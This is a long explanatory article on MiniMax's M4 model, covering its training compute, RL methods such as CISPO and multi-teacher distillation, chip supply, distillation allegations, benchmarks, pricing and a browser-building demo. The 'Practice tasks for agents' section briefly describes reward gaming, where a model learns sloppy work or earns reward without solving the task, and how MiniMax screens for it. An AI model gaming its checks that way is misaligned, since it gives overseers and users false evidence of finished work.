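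The Russian site SecurityLab reports that MiniMax plans to raise reinforcement learning (RL) from 20% to 50% of pretraining compute in later models. That would increase the combined compute for the two stages by 25% if pretraining stayed the same. Keeping the total fixed would instead require cutting pretraining compute by a fifth.

Turning these shares into amounts requires the number of pretraining tokens, *D*, which MiniMax does not appear to have published. At six operations per active parameter for each token, M4's pretraining took roughly

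$$C \approx 6 \times (66 \times 10^{9}) \times D$$

operations, leaving out the comparisons in attention. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion, so the likely range for M4 is wide.

The last column of the table converts operations into time on H800s, the Nvidia chips DeepSeek used to train V3. V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, took 2.664 million H800-hours to pretrain, according to DeepSeek's technical report. The estimate assumes that M4 would have run as efficiently as V3.

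| Pretraining tokens | Pretraining (10<sup>24</sup> operations) | RL at 20% | RL at 50% | Pretraining time on 10,000 H800s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 4.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 13 days |
| 20 trillion | 7.9 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 27 days |
| 30 trillion | 11.9 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 40 days |
| 40 trillion | 15.8 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 54 days |

Above about 21 trillion tokens, pretraining and RL together would exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

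The final training run was probably a small part of what MiniMax spent. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that the company rented 512 H800s for three weeks for $534,700, or about $2.07 per chip-hour. At that price, pretraining M4 on 20 trillion tokens would cost about $13 million. MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development in the first half of 2026. Chip rents may well have risen since 2025, but even a fivefold increase would leave most of that budget for experiments, failed runs, data, staff and video models.

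M4's low active parameter count makes this training feasible. A dense model of the same total size would need three years to train on 20 trillion tokens with the same 10,000 chips.

It is also unclear whether the 20% is a share of operations or of chip time. Each RL token takes about eight operations per active parameter, two to generate it and six to train on it. If MiniMax counted operations, 20 trillion tokens of pretraining would correspond to about 3 trillion tokens of RL. If it counted chip time, the number of RL tokens would be smaller, because chips do fewer operations per second when generating tokens.

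### Which chips did the pretraining?

MiniMax does not appear to have named the chips. It wrote in its launch post that in most stages of development, including pretraining, it "hit the power wall on multiple chip platforms". This means the chips drew as much electricity as they can, which is a sign that they were in heavy use. The wording suggests that pretraining used more than one chip family, but it could also mean that each stage used a different one.

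The post names only two Chinese products, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and T-Head's Zhenwu M890 supernode, and press accounts disagree about how MiniMax used them. Yicai reported that MiniMax used them to train a model of this size. Caixin wrote that MiniMax deployed and optimised M4 on Chinese chips for inference (running a trained model).

Both accounts can be right, because RL includes a great deal of inference. The model first attempts tasks, which is the same work as answering customers, and the chips then calculate how to change its parameters. In its launch post, MiniMax credits M4's inference throughput on the 950DT with making large-scale RL cheap.

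Huawei's schedule also makes it unlikely that MiniMax used the 950DT for most of the pretraining. In September 2025, Huawei said the chip would be available in the fourth quarter of 2026. MiniMax was already describing expanded RL as the model's next step in late August, so much of the pretraining had probably happened by then. Huawei may have given MiniMax early units, but it is unlikely to have supplied enough to pretrain a model this large.

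### Practice tasks for agents

RL needs tasks whose results a computer can check. According to 雷峰网, MiniMax produces them with a system called MSynth. Each task has a query that states the goal, a world for the model to work in, and a verifier that checks the result. For a coding task, these might be a bug report, a copy of the program and a set of tests.

RL adjusts the model towards whatever scores well, so the model learns to do sloppy work if the verifier's tests are too loose, and to avoid valid solutions if the tests reject them. MiniMax therefore passes each task through three automated roles. An author builds the task, a solver attempts it independently, and a reviewer examines the outcome. The reviewer also looks for ways to earn the reward without solving the problem.

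MiniMax takes some tasks from real work and writes others to target the model's weaknesses. It also looks for recurring failures in records of live use and, with permission, restores snapshots of users' workspaces. The tasks can then change as the model improves.

A system called Forge runs the attempts. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) says that the first version, introduced with M2.5, proved that the company could train any agent, including "black-box" agents whose inner workings the training system cannot see. The second version had to handle a model of about 3 trillion parameters, a million-token context and clusters of 10,000 AI chips.

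Failures are frequent at that scale. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would lose one about every four hours. MiniMax also runs on the order of a million sandboxes, and an agent's task can last for hours, so restarting everything after each fault would waste a lot of work. The company says it built fault tolerance into the training and inference software, the clusters and the sandboxes, so that a single failure no longer interrupts training.

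### How CISPO decides what to learn from an attempt

After the model finishes a batch of attempts, the RL algorithm sets how strongly each token in them changes the parameters. M4 uses CISPO (Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization), which the M1 paper introduced.

Like several earlier methods, CISPO has the model try the same task many times and compares the scores. An attempt's advantage, *A*, is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of four attempts succeeds and scores 1, and the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely.

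Generating attempts is expensive, so developers use each batch for several updates. For M1 it was 16. After the first update, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the attempts. The importance ratio measures the difference for each token:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t)}$$

Here π<sub>old</sub> is the probability that the token *o<sub>t</sub>* had, given the text before it, when the model wrote it, and π<sub>new</sub> is its probability now. Ordinary clipping, as in the widely used algorithms PPO and GRPO, maximises

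$$\min\big(r_t A,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function holds the ratio between two limits, typically 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token from a successful attempt passes the upper limit, the expression stops depending on the token's probability. The token then has no further effect on the parameters for the rest of the batch.

This affects rare tokens far more than common ones. A token with a probability of 2% reaches a ratio of 1.2 when it rises to 2.4%, while a token at 90% can never reach that ratio, because its probability would have to exceed 100%. The M1 paper found that the tokens lost in this way included "However", "Recheck" and "Wait", which often begin a passage where a model checks its reasoning. RL should reinforce these tokens, but they are rare in a model that has not yet learned to check its work.

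CISPO limits the ratio but keeps the token. Its objective is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \operatorname{sg}(\hat r_{i,t})\,A_i\,\log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t})\right], \qquad \hat r_{i,t} = \operatorname{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})$$

The sum runs over every token *t* of every attempt *i*, and |*o<sub>i</sub>*| is the length of attempt *i*. The sg ("stop-gradient") makes the software treat the clipped ratio as a fixed weight. The token's probability also appears in the logarithm, outside the clip, so every token still affects the parameters. In practice M1 used only the clip's upper limit.

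The table shows how much weight the token "Wait" in the successful attempt above has in raising its own probability. The CISPO limit of 2 is assumed for this example.

| | First update | A later update on the same batch |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Wait" | 2% | 5% |
| Importance ratio | 1 | 2.5 |
| Weight with no clipping | 1.73 | 4.33 |
| Weight with ordinary clipping at 1.2 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Weight with CISPO, limit 2 | 1.73 | 3.46 |

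In return, CISPO gives up the safeguard in ordinary clipping that stops a token's probability from rising too far within one batch. CISPO limits the size of each update but lets the updates continue. However, it also limits the update for a token from a failed attempt when that token's probability has risen sharply, which ordinary clipping does not. 雷峰网 adds that dividing by the total number of tokens keeps long and short attempts on the same scale.

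MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO, from DeepSeek, and DAPO, from ByteDance, by training Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, CISPO did better than both after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO in half as many. This test used one dense model on short, easily checked problems, which is very different from training a 2.74-trillion-parameter MoE to work on software for hours. Some independent support comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which also found that CISPO beat DAPO and adopted it for its recommended training method.

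Mixing chip families makes training harder because their rounding differs slightly. If one kind of chip generates an attempt and another trains on it, the same token can get slightly different probabilities, so the ratio can move away from 1 before any update. A similar mismatch between M1's training and inference software kept that model's scores from rising. MiniMax fixed it by calculating the final layer at 32-bit precision. M4 probably needed more care, since a rounding difference can also change which expert a router chooses.

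### Four-bit numbers and shorter attempts

MiniMax also ran part of M4's RL with four-bit numbers, which saves memory and computing time. However, RL mostly makes small changes to the weights, and rounding to four bits can erase them. A common four-bit format has no value between 2 and 3. If training raises a weight from 2.10 to 2.14, ordinary rounding gives 2 both times, so the copy of the model that attempts the tasks doesn't change.

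雷峰网 reports two remedies. One is stochastic rounding, which would turn 2.14 into 3 with 14% probability and into 2 otherwise, so that errors in individual weights average out over many weights. The other is to start RL from the high-precision weights of the SFT model. This plausibly helps because unrounded weights lie at all distances from the rounding thresholds, so even a small update pushes some of them across.

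MiniMax used an optimiser called Muon, which sets the size and direction of each update, for the large grids of parameters. It used the older AdamW for the vocabulary table and a few other parts. AdamW scales up weak training signals, which over a long run can add up to a drift unrelated to the task. MiniMax adjusted a stabilising term in AdamW to reduce this drift.

M4's training also penalised both reasoning tokens and the number of turns, relative to other attempts at the same task. Penalising only long reasoning, as developers often do, can lead an agent to think less in each turn but call more tools and make more corrections. With a fixed limit, all the attempts at a hard task might receive the maximum penalty, so training would not favour the shortest. On DeepSWE, a test of coding agents, the combined penalty cut total output by about 20% and improved results.

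### Merging 28 specialists into one model

The specialists are complete models, unrelated to the 384 experts inside each of M4's MoE layers. MiniMax's post refers to 28 distinct domains, but 雷峰网's more precise account of the technical report gives 28 task tracks in more than seven domains, so several specialists share a field such as coding. People who work in these fields took part in the training, according to 自由時報's *中國MiniMax推出2.74兆參數M4模型可降低對高頻寬記憶體依賴* (2026).

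Separate training suits a company with a mix of chips. Each specialist has its own tasks, reward rules and sandboxes, and can train on its own cluster, even one with a different kind of chip. Clusters in different places don't need a fast connection. Separate training also keeps progress in one field from undoing progress in another, at least until the specialists are merged.

"Merging" suggests that MiniMax combined the specialists' parameters. What it did was closer to teaching, by a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs or judgements of another. Xiaomi had already used a method of the same name for its MiMo-V2-Flash model. For M4 it works like this:

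1. The general model, as the student, attempts a task in its own way.
2. The specialist for that field reads the attempt and works out how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
3. The difference between the two models' probabilities becomes the training signal. In the usual form of on-policy distillation, it is

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{specialist}}(o_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(o_t)$$

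4. Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely.

If the student gave a token a probability of 30% and the specialist gives it 60%, the signal is +0.69. If the specialist gives it 3%, the signal is −2.3. RL usually gives one score for a whole attempt, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, whereas here the student gets a score for every token.

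The specialist doesn't have to run the task again, and a model can process a finished text much faster than it can write one. The specialist also sends back only one number per token, whereas its full set of probabilities would be about 200,000 numbers per token with a vocabulary the size of M2's. But from that one number, the student can learn only that the specialist gave its choice a low score, not what the specialist would have written. If the student never tries a good approach, the specialist can't reward it.

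Long tasks still take a lot of computing power, so MiniMax first trained the student on only the opening part of each attempt, then lengthened that part once the student had caught up. This may also make the specialist's marks more reliable, because a student that goes wrong early leads the specialist into situations that weren't in its own training. On DeepSWE and two other agent tests, the staged method nearly matched or slightly beat the specialists, using about 40% of the chip time that training on full attempts took.

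雷峰网 also reports that MiniMax lowered Muon's momentum, which determines how much past updates influence the next one, from 0.95 to 0.80. The average gap between specialist and student narrowed from about −0.060 to −0.048, which means that a specialist on average considered the student's tokens about 95% as likely as the student did, up from 94%. The gap was already small, and an average over all tokens is weak evidence about the few decisions that a long task depends on.

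### What early versions of M4 did in M4's development

Earlier versions of M4 helped to prepare training data, run and revise the reinforcement learning, speed up the infrastructure and monitor training, according to iFeng. MiniMax says this work used about 15% of the computing power for post-training research and development, and describes it as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

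The 15% is a share of computing power, so it doesn't show how much MiniMax gained from the model's help. The company could have used the same chips for more RL, and it has not published a comparison of how fast the work went with and without that help. The figure also doesn't show how much people still decided, because an agent that watches a training run overnight might use as many tokens as one that designs a new algorithm.

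### Chip supply and the November export rule

In earlier papers, MiniMax disclosed which chips it used. It pretrained Text-01 on 1,500 to 2,500 H800s, and also used H800s for M1's RL. The H800 has slower connections between chips than the H100, and Nvidia made it for the Chinese market until the US banned its sale to China in October 2023.

In the M4 launch post, MiniMax complains of "relatively limited HBM resources available domestically". The company does not appear to have disclosed how many chips it has, what share of them are Chinese, or how much computing power it rents abroad.

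Export controls stopped Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's best chips, but the companies could still legally rent them remotely in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Advanced AI chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

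The rule came two weeks before M4's launch, too late to affect its pretraining or most of its RL, but it could affect MiniMax's next model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. There is no similar estimate for MiniMax, and the effect on it depends on how much computing power it rents. Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in early December.

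Pretraining would suffer most from a loss of Nvidia chips, because it depends mainly on arithmetic, where the 950DT is furthest behind. RL is easier to move to Chinese chips, because generating attempts at problems depends more on memory. MiniMax's plan to raise RL to 50% of pretraining compute would therefore shift work towards the stage that Chinese chips handle best, though the company hasn't given that as its reason.

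### Did MiniMax train on American models' answers?

MOPD distils MiniMax's own models, whereas the dispute between American and Chinese companies is about distilling another company's models, usually by sending a closed model many questions and training on its replies.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, mostly on coding and tool use. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic based this attribution on the accounts' metadata and infrastructure and on the timing of MiniMax's product plans. Outsiders cannot check this evidence, and Anthropic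 competes with MiniMax for customers.

In September, three US security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

Reuters covered the dispute in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, which doesn't address the charge about fraudulent accounts. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

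The 13 million exchanges that Anthropic alleges would be a tiny amount of data for pretraining. If each contained 2,000 tokens of answers, they would total 26 billion tokens, about 0.1% of a 20-trillion-token pretraining run. But they would be a very large dataset for supervised fine-tuning, which uses far less data and depends more on its quality.

None of this establishes how M4 acquired its abilities. The alleged campaign took place at least nine months before M4's launch, when MiniMax was working on the M2 series. M4 may still have benefited indirectly if MiniMax kept the data or used older models to prepare new training material. MOPD would be hard to do with a closed American model as the teacher, because it needs the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote, and companies that sell access to closed models generally return only text.

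RL depends less on having a stronger model to copy, because a verifier can reward a solution that no existing model would have written. 雷峰网 writes that tighter limits on distillation and the shortage of advanced chips give Chinese developers reason to look for another way to improve their models, and it presents M4's large-scale RL as that way.

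## How well does M4 perform?

M4 performs about as well as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and costs about half as much per task. Both rank below the leading closed models. M4's lead over Kimi is much clearer in MiniMax's own results than in outside tests.

### MiniMax's own table

MiniMax published scores on 30 benchmarks. According to *MiniMax M4 출시*, M4 leads the open-weight models on 27 of them, and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads on the other three. M4 counts as open-weight here only because MiniMax has promised to release the weights. Caixin lists five groups of tests: coding by agents, scientific research and systems engineering, general agent abilities, chips, and finance and business.

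Most of the tests that matter for the comparisons below give the model a job to do rather than a question to answer:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 tests coding at the level of a whole repository, as IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026) describes it. The model has to find the right files in a large program and change them without breaking the rest.
- SWE-Marathon, as its name suggests, consists of long software engineering tasks.
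- Terminal-Bench puts the model at a command line, where it might have to compile a program or repair a server. Automated tests then check the state of the machine.
- OSWorld has the model operate ordinary desktop software by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard.
- Code Arena shows people two working web pages or apps that anonymous models built from the same request, and asks which is better.

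Coming first on 27 tests is a weaker result than it sounds, because a lead of half a point counts as much as a lead of 20. MiniMax also chose which tests to include, and even an honest developer will tend to pick tests of the skills it worked on, which favours its own model.

M4 is well behind the best closed models. On FrontierCode-AA 2.0 it scored 33.0, against 48.8 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On SWE-Marathon it scored 44.0, against 73.3 for the closed model MiniMax compared it with.

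The gap is larger on the longer tasks, as one would expect if errors build up. Suppose a task has 40 stages and a failure at any of them ruins the result. A model that gets each stage right 98.0% of the time would finish 45% of such tasks, and one that does so 99.2% of the time would finish 73%. This example is too simple, because real agents can notice mistakes and go back, but it shows how a small difference in reliability at each stage can greatly change how many tasks a model finishes.

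MiniMax doesn't dispute the gap. Ryan Lee, its head of developer relations, said on 5 December that the next model, M4.1, was already in development, but he wouldn't promise that it would beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### Unequal comparisons

Four of MiniMax's 30 comparisons have a known flaw, and *MiniMax M4 출시* lists them all.

On Code Arena, the other models' scores come from human votes, while M4's comes from AutoEval, an automatic evaluation. A likely reason is that M4 was not yet public when MiniMax compiled the table, so too few people had voted on it. Code Arena converts votes into ratings like those of chess players. In the usual form of such ratings, a model that leads another by *d* points should win this share of the votes between them:

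$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A 50-point lead corresponds to winning 57% of the votes. If people rated M4 and a rival equally, an automatic judge that picked M4 in 57 of 100 comparisons would still put it 50 points ahead. Such a bias could easily arise, for example if the judge scored elaborate animation higher than people do.

The OSWorld score that MiniMax gives for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from a different set of tasks than M4's, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. It isn't clear which model the mismatch favours. It doesn't affect M4's rank among open-weight models, because Fable is closed.

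The two finance tests have a different problem, because MiniMax's own M3.1 Flash graded the answers. It may have been trained on some of the same data as M4, so it may give higher scores to M4's style of writing. It is also weaker than the models it graded. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, gives it 29 points on the index where M4 has 47. A weak grader can miss errors in a fluent financial analysis, which would help any model that writes convincingly, not just MiniMax's.

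These flaws don't overturn the overall result. Only the flaws in three tests, Code Arena and the two finance tests, could affect the ranking among open-weight models. Without those three, M4 would still be first on at least 24 of the remaining 27.

### Artificial Analysis's results

The most useful outside evidence is from Artificial Analysis, which tested M4 through MiniMax's API. Its Intelligence Index (version 5.0.2) combines nine tests. FrontierCode-AA 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and Terminal-Bench-Science test coding or command-line work. HLE-Diamond contains very hard academic questions, CritPt contains research-level physics problems, and AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge and penalises confident wrong answers. The other three, AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA and GDP.pdf, also count towards Artificial Analysis's indexes for finance and business strategy.

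M4 scored 47, level with Kimi K3.1 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. IT之家 reports several of the individual results:

| | MiniMax M4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Qwen4-Max | GLM-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v5.0.2 | 47 | 47 | – | – |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 33% | 25% | 26% | 28% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 56% | 68% | – | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 43% | – | – | – |

Artificial Analysis's FrontierCode result of 33% matches the figure in MiniMax's table. MiniMax may have taken its figure from Artificial Analysis, since outside organisations ran some of the tests in the table through the API. Either way, the score does not depend on MiniMax's own reporting, and it is the best evidence that M4 leads the other Chinese models in repository-level coding.

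On Terminal-Bench the ranking is reversed, and the gap is larger. Both tests involve programming, so M4 can't be called better or worse than Kimi at coding in general. FrontierCode mostly tests changes to an existing program, while Terminal-Bench includes much more work with the operating system and other people's tools.

Neither margin is very precise. Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier version, had 89 tasks. If version 4.1 has about as many, the 12-point gap comes to 11 tasks. With *n* tasks and a success rate of *p*, the standard error of a score is

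$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

or about 5 percentage points for each of the two models, and about 7 for the difference between them. A gap of 12 points could then still be partly luck in which tasks the benchmark's makers happened to choose. The real uncertainty is somewhat smaller, because both models attempted the same tasks and probably found many of the same ones hard.

M4 beats Kimi on nearly all of MiniMax's tests but only ties it on Artificial Analysis's index. This can happen because the two sets of tests are different and an index reflects margins, so one large loss can offset several narrow wins. Artificial Analysis also has no stake in which model comes out ahead. For a general comparison, the tie is a better summary than 27 wins to three on MiniMax's tests.

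M4's rank depends on which models are counted. *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (2026), by a commentator on 虎嗅网 who had used M4 for two days, puts it 12th on the index, behind 11 closed models and tied with Kimi for first among open models. Artificial Analysis's own page ranks M4 41st out of 99 in its price class, but that list probably includes the same model several times at different reasoning settings. The median score in the class is 43, so M4 is slightly above the middle of a group of strong models.

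Artificial Analysis also labels M4 "proprietary", because the weights aren't available. By its classification, M4 doesn't yet belong in a ranking of open-weight models.

Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. In October, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on version 4.3.2. Its drop to 47 reflects a change of tests, so comparing October's 55 with M4's 47 would wrongly suggest that Kimi is far ahead.

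The 虎嗅网 commentator also reports that M4 ranks first among open models on the code and agent leaderboards run by Arena, the organisation behind Code Arena. The article doesn't give the scores or the number of votes, and it's unclear whether the code ranking comes from people or from the automatic evaluation that MiniMax used. These rankings are therefore weaker evidence than the results from Artificial Analysis.

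### Prices and the cost of a task

M4's low price is a clearer advantage over Kimi than its test scores. These are the prices per million tokens outside China, with Kimi's taken from Artificial Analysis's October page:

| | MiniMax M4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi's price relative to M4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.80 | $2.00 | 2.5 times |
| Cached input | $0.05 | $0.20 | 4 times |
| Output | $3.10 | $10.00 | 3.2 times |
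| Average cost of an index task | $1.74 | $3.68 | 2.1 times |

The median prices in M4's class are $2.00 for input and $10.00 for output, the same as Kimi's.

If both models had used the same number of tokens in the same proportions, Kimi would have cost between 2.5 and four times as much as M4. The last row of the table shows that it cost only 2.1 times as much, so M4 must have used more tokens to get the same score, or less of its input was cached.

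Artificial Analysis counted 143 million output tokens from M4 over the whole index, twice the median for its class. This offsets part of the saving from M4's low price. Its output price is less than a third of the median, but 37 of the 98 models in its class cost less per task.

Output is still the smaller part of the cost. M4 processed 13.9 billion input tokens during the tests, nearly 100 for every output token, because agents reread their context at every step. The 143 million output tokens cost about $440. The input would cost about $700 if every token came from the cache and $11,100 if none did, so it makes up at least three-fifths of the total.

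For a company that runs agents, MiniMax's five-cent price for cached input matters more than its $3.10 price for output. If the company's software changes the beginning of the prompt at every step, it can't use the cache and would pay up to 16 times as much for the same input.

Someone who asks short questions with no history pays mostly for output. M4's output price is about a third of Kimi's, but its longer answers offset some of the saving.

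### Speed

M4 generates text quickly but takes a long time to finish tasks. Artificial Analysis measured a speed of 146 tokens per second and an average of 16.9 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes. Given that speed, tasks most likely take long because M4 generates many tokens. The first token of the answer arrived after about 57 seconds, enough time to generate about 8,000 tokens of reasoning.

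MiniMax claims that M4 has three times Kimi's throughput per chip at 100 tokens per second. The measured speed is higher than that, and M4's lead shrinks at higher speeds, so the claim may not describe the service customers used in the first days after launch.

The difference between token speed and the time taken to finish a task also explains why early users disagree about how fast M4 is. 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026), a review by a Chinese technology site with pre-launch access, calls M4 quick, at about 120 tokens per second, but reports that some complex jobs took 40 to 50 minutes. The 虎嗅网 commentator found M4 rather slow because even a simple web page took at least ten minutes.

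智东西's *重回牌桌，手握王炸，MiniMax用M4打了翻身仗* (2026) reports that one user had M4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra each build a pixel-style beach volleyball game. M4 took 1 hour and 29 minutes and cost $1.97, while Astra took 51 minutes and cost $12.28. Astra was 38 minutes faster for an extra $10.31, or about $16 per hour saved. That is cheap if someone has to wait for the result, but poor value if the job runs overnight. This was one run of one task, and the article doesn't compare the quality of the two games.

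### What early users found

M4 impressed reviewers most when it wrote code for visuals, such as 3D scenes, games and animated web pages. 爱范儿 had it build a steam train with sound effects, a city with a flying taxi, and a working imitation of the macOS desktop. When the reviewers asked it to add a browser to the desktop and repair the music player, M4 fixed the player without breaking other features. It did worse with human figures, especially faces.

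爱范儿 concluded that M4 matches GPT-6.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in front-end coding, which is programming what users see, but this is probably too generous. The 虎嗅网 commentator asked several models for a skiing game and found M4's better than the one from OpenAI's Sol but worse than Opus 5.5's. Attractive demonstrations also leave out much of what FrontierCode tests. A new game can be impressive even if its code would be hard to maintain, and it doesn't have to fit code that somebody else wrote, as a change to an existing program does.

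Two of 爱范儿's tests give more evidence of how M4 performs as an agent. In one, M4 had to edit a batch of photographs in Adobe's Lightroom Classic. Other software has almost no access to the program's controls, so M4 had to work from what was on the screen. It began by applying a preset to one photo at a time, then found a command that changed many photos together, and finished in 16 minutes. DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash had taken 40 minutes to edit the same number of photos because it edited them one by one throughout.

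In the other, two copies of M4 built a tool that lets ticket buyers see the view from any of nearly 50,000 seats in a stadium. One wrote the code, and the other advised it and looked for faults. They finished in an hour and a half with more than 7,000 lines of code. Another Chinese model of similar size, which 爱范儿 doesn't name, needed three and a half hours with the same instructions.

爱范儿 judged M4 the best Chinese model for office work and research reports, but somewhat weaker than Google's Gemini 4 models. The reviewers designed and judged all these one-off trials themselves. Such trials are good for finding particular faults, such as the faces, but much less reliable for ranking models.

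### The 24-hour web browser

For the launch, MiniMax had M4 write a desktop web browser. SecurityLab gives the fullest account. M4 started with an empty directory and had 24 hours. MiniMax barred it from using Chromium, WebKit or Gecko, the engines behind today's main browsers, or V8, Google's JavaScript engine. MiniMax says M4 made more than 4,000 tool calls and wrote 120,000 lines of Rust code. The browser handled HTML and CSS, which define a page's content and layout, drew two kinds of graphics, and ran JavaScript with its own engine. It scored 100 out of 100 on Acid3, a test of web standards.

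These numbers are plausible given M4's speed. At roughly ten tokens per line, the code comes to 1.2 million tokens. At 100 tokens per second, M4 could write that in three hours and 20 minutes, leaving more than 20 hours for reasoning, running tests and rewriting. On average it made a tool call about every 21 seconds.

By the same estimate, the finished program was too large to fit in M4's million-token context window, so M4 must have gone back to files it had written hours earlier. As 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事”* (2026) points out, an error in one component can make later work fail, so M4 had to keep track of what it had done and find its own mistakes.

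The job would have been cheap at MiniMax's public prices. One agent writing nonstop for 24 hours at 100 tokens per second would produce 8.6 million tokens, which cost $27. Rereading 300,000 cached tokens at each of 4,000 calls would add $60. MiniMax may have run several agents at once and may have had failed attempts before this one, so the true cost could be several times higher.

Acid3 is a web page with 100 small tests. The Web Standards Project, a group that campaigned for common standards, published it in 2008. The tests check, for example, whether scripts can change a page correctly and whether style rules apply to the right elements. A browser needs a working JavaScript engine to run them at all. A score of 100 is therefore good evidence that the main parts of M4's browser worked together.

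But Acid3 is 18 years old. It doesn't cover the layout methods that most current sites use, or most of what developers have added to JavaScript since 2008. Web standards have also changed so that some of the results it expects are no longer correct, and by 2017 Chrome, Firefox and Safari no longer scored 100. The score also doesn't measure security, which matters because a browser runs code from strangers. SecurityLab cautions that passing Acid3 doesn't make a browser ready for everyday use.

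Acid3 was also a convenient target, though the work was not trivial. Anyone can read the test's source code, and the page displays a score, so an agent can keep changing its program until the score rises. Most large software projects have no such score. M4 had probably also seen a good deal of open-source browser code in training.

The developer of *cwbrowser*, working alone, took two years to reach 100 on Acid3 with a new engine, and still used Google's V8 for JavaScript, reasoning that a fast modern replacement would take about a decade to write. M4 wrote its own JavaScript engine in a day, but passing Acid3 requires a far less capable engine than running today's websites does.

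In *AI is building me a web browser*, Rašić (2026) describes a longer experiment with Anthropic's Claude. After seven weeks, Claude's browser could display a post on X, a large modern site that relies heavily on JavaScript. This doesn't show that Claude is slower than M4, because the two projects had different goals. Rašić wanted to see how an autonomous system behaves over a long period. Checking which popular sites people can open, log in to and use in M4's browser would be a better test of it than Acid3.

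## Do agents need trillions of parameters?

An agent can work through many steps unaided with far fewer than a trillion parameters. Larger models tend to complete longer tasks, but the advantage grows gradually with size, and better training can provide some of the same benefit.

According to the July coverage, unnamed analysts consider a trillion parameters a critical threshold for agents. The Reuters text in The Standard adds that ordinary chatbots run into "mathematical limitations" on long independent tasks. It doesn't specify these limitations, but the most likely one is that small errors compound.

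### How small errors compound

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p<sup>n</sup>*:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
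| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the task length *H* that a model completes with probability *s*:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Halving a model's error rate per step roughly doubles the length of the task it can complete half the time. Improving from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step barely changes results on short questions, but it raises this length from 69 steps to 138. The research group METR found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. Sinha and colleagues point out that smaller and smaller gains in accuracy per step are enough to sustain such growth.

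This is a good argument for paying a lot for a small gain in reliability. It shows that agents need a trillion parameters only if larger models make fewer mistakes per step, and if mistakes become rare enough only at around that size. The formula doesn't establish either condition. Success on a long task can rise steeply with *p*, so a test score can jump even when the model's reliability has improved smoothly.

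### Where the calculation breaks down

Steps are not independent. An agent that makes no mistakes on half its tasks and gets 98% of steps right on the rest would average 99% per step but complete 57% of 100-step tasks, well above the 37% in the table. Dependence can also lower the completion rate, because one mistake can lead to others.

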